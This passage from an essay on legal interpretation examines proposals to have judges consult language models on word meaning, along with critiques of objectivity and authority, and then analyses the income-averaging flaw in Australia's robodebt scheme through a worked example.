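Supporters of language models hope to reduce this freedom to pick and choose. They have proposed two methods, which Pruss and Allen illustrate with the rule against vehicles in a park. In one, the judge asks a model what percentage of the public would call a bicycle a vehicle. In the other, the judge uses the lists of numbers, or vectors, by which a model represents words. If **u** and **v** are the vectors for "vehicle" and "bicycle", their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

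cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|).

A value near 1 means the two words occur in similar contexts. The results of both methods correlate significantly with a survey in which 2,800 English speakers said which objects were vehicles.

Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model matched public opinion very closely, using it would not make judging objective. A judge would still have choices to make. Suppose a model estimates that 55% of people would call a bicycle a vehicle, and gives the two words a similarity of 0.6. The judge must decide whether either number is high enough to justify fining a cyclist. That depends on how bad it is to punish somebody under a doubtful rule, which neither number measures. The judge also chooses the model, the question and how much context to include. In Anna's case, "Are former partners who share a flat a couple?" may get a different answer from "Do people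 who share rent and meals live as a couple?"

The survey had a similar limitation. It asked people what a vehicle is, not whether the park should exclude an ambulance on its way to an injured child. Pruss and Allen argue that deciding how a legal term applies always involves a value judgment of this kind. They also deny that a model's estimate of what people think has democratic authority. Voters elect legislators to enact a text, but nobody has authorised the writers of the advertisements and online posts in a model's training data to decide what that text requires.

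*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's method assumes both that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption. For example, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert object that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the training data represent ordinary speech. The first assumption matters more in a case like *Snell*, which reaches court because both readings are reasonable. A confident answer can hide the rival reading and make a choice between values look like a fact about English.

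Measuring how a model interprets a word is not straightforward either. Some researchers infer this from the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its reply. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites work in which the answer implied by these probabilities differed from the written answer more than 60% of the time. Two judges could therefore consult the same model about the same word and report different meanings because they read its output differently.

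Legal standards such as the "reasonable person" test pose a related problem. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study by Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger, Nirav Patel and others, who compared chatbots' judgments of reasonableness with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

Newsom's proposal could still make judging more uniform and, in some cases, more impartial. If courts agreed in advance on a model, a question and a threshold, judges would have less room to choose a source whose definition suited them. But this agreement would not establish that the question was the one the legislature had answered.

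### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme uniformly applied a rule that did not match the law to a very large number of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave income for a longer period, often a year. From 2015, when people did not supply details of their earnings, the scheme divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights and claimed back any apparent overpayment.

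Suppose Leila earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a claimant loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The calculation is:

1. Leila's income for the year is 13 × $1,000 = $13,000.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is $500 each.
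3. On an income of $500, her benefit should have been 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $200 lower.
4. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe 13 × $200 = $2,600.

Leila owes nothing. The method is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but benefits exist largely for people whose earnings vary. A computer could repeat this calculation exactly for everyone, and every copy of the program would give the same result, unlike the 52 programs for counting speeding offences.

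The scheme was uniform only superficially. It treated Leila the same as somebody who had secretly earned $500 a fortnight while claiming benefits, though the law treated them differently. People whom the law treated alike could also get different results. If a colleague had the same earnings as Leila but still had payslips from several years earlier, the colleague could disprove the debt and Leila could not. The scheme was therefore not fully impartial either, because the outcome depended on who had kept their payslips, which was irrelevant under the rule about income.

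Robodebt departed from the statute, and a faithful encoding would have used each fortnight's income. Formalists can answer that this is why it failed. But the government did not hold those figures for everyone, and averaging was attractive because it needed only the data already on file. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that raising debts this way would not be consistent with the legislation, but the government did not concede the point in court until November 2019.

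An official who misreads a statute is likely to disagree with colleagues, which gives a supervisor a reason to check who is right. Robodebt made the same mistake consistently, so there was no such disagreement, and the people who received demands had to discover the mistake and appeal. Some won, and from 2017 members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not take those rulings to a higher court, which might have settled the question for everyone, and it kept issuing debts calculated the same way.
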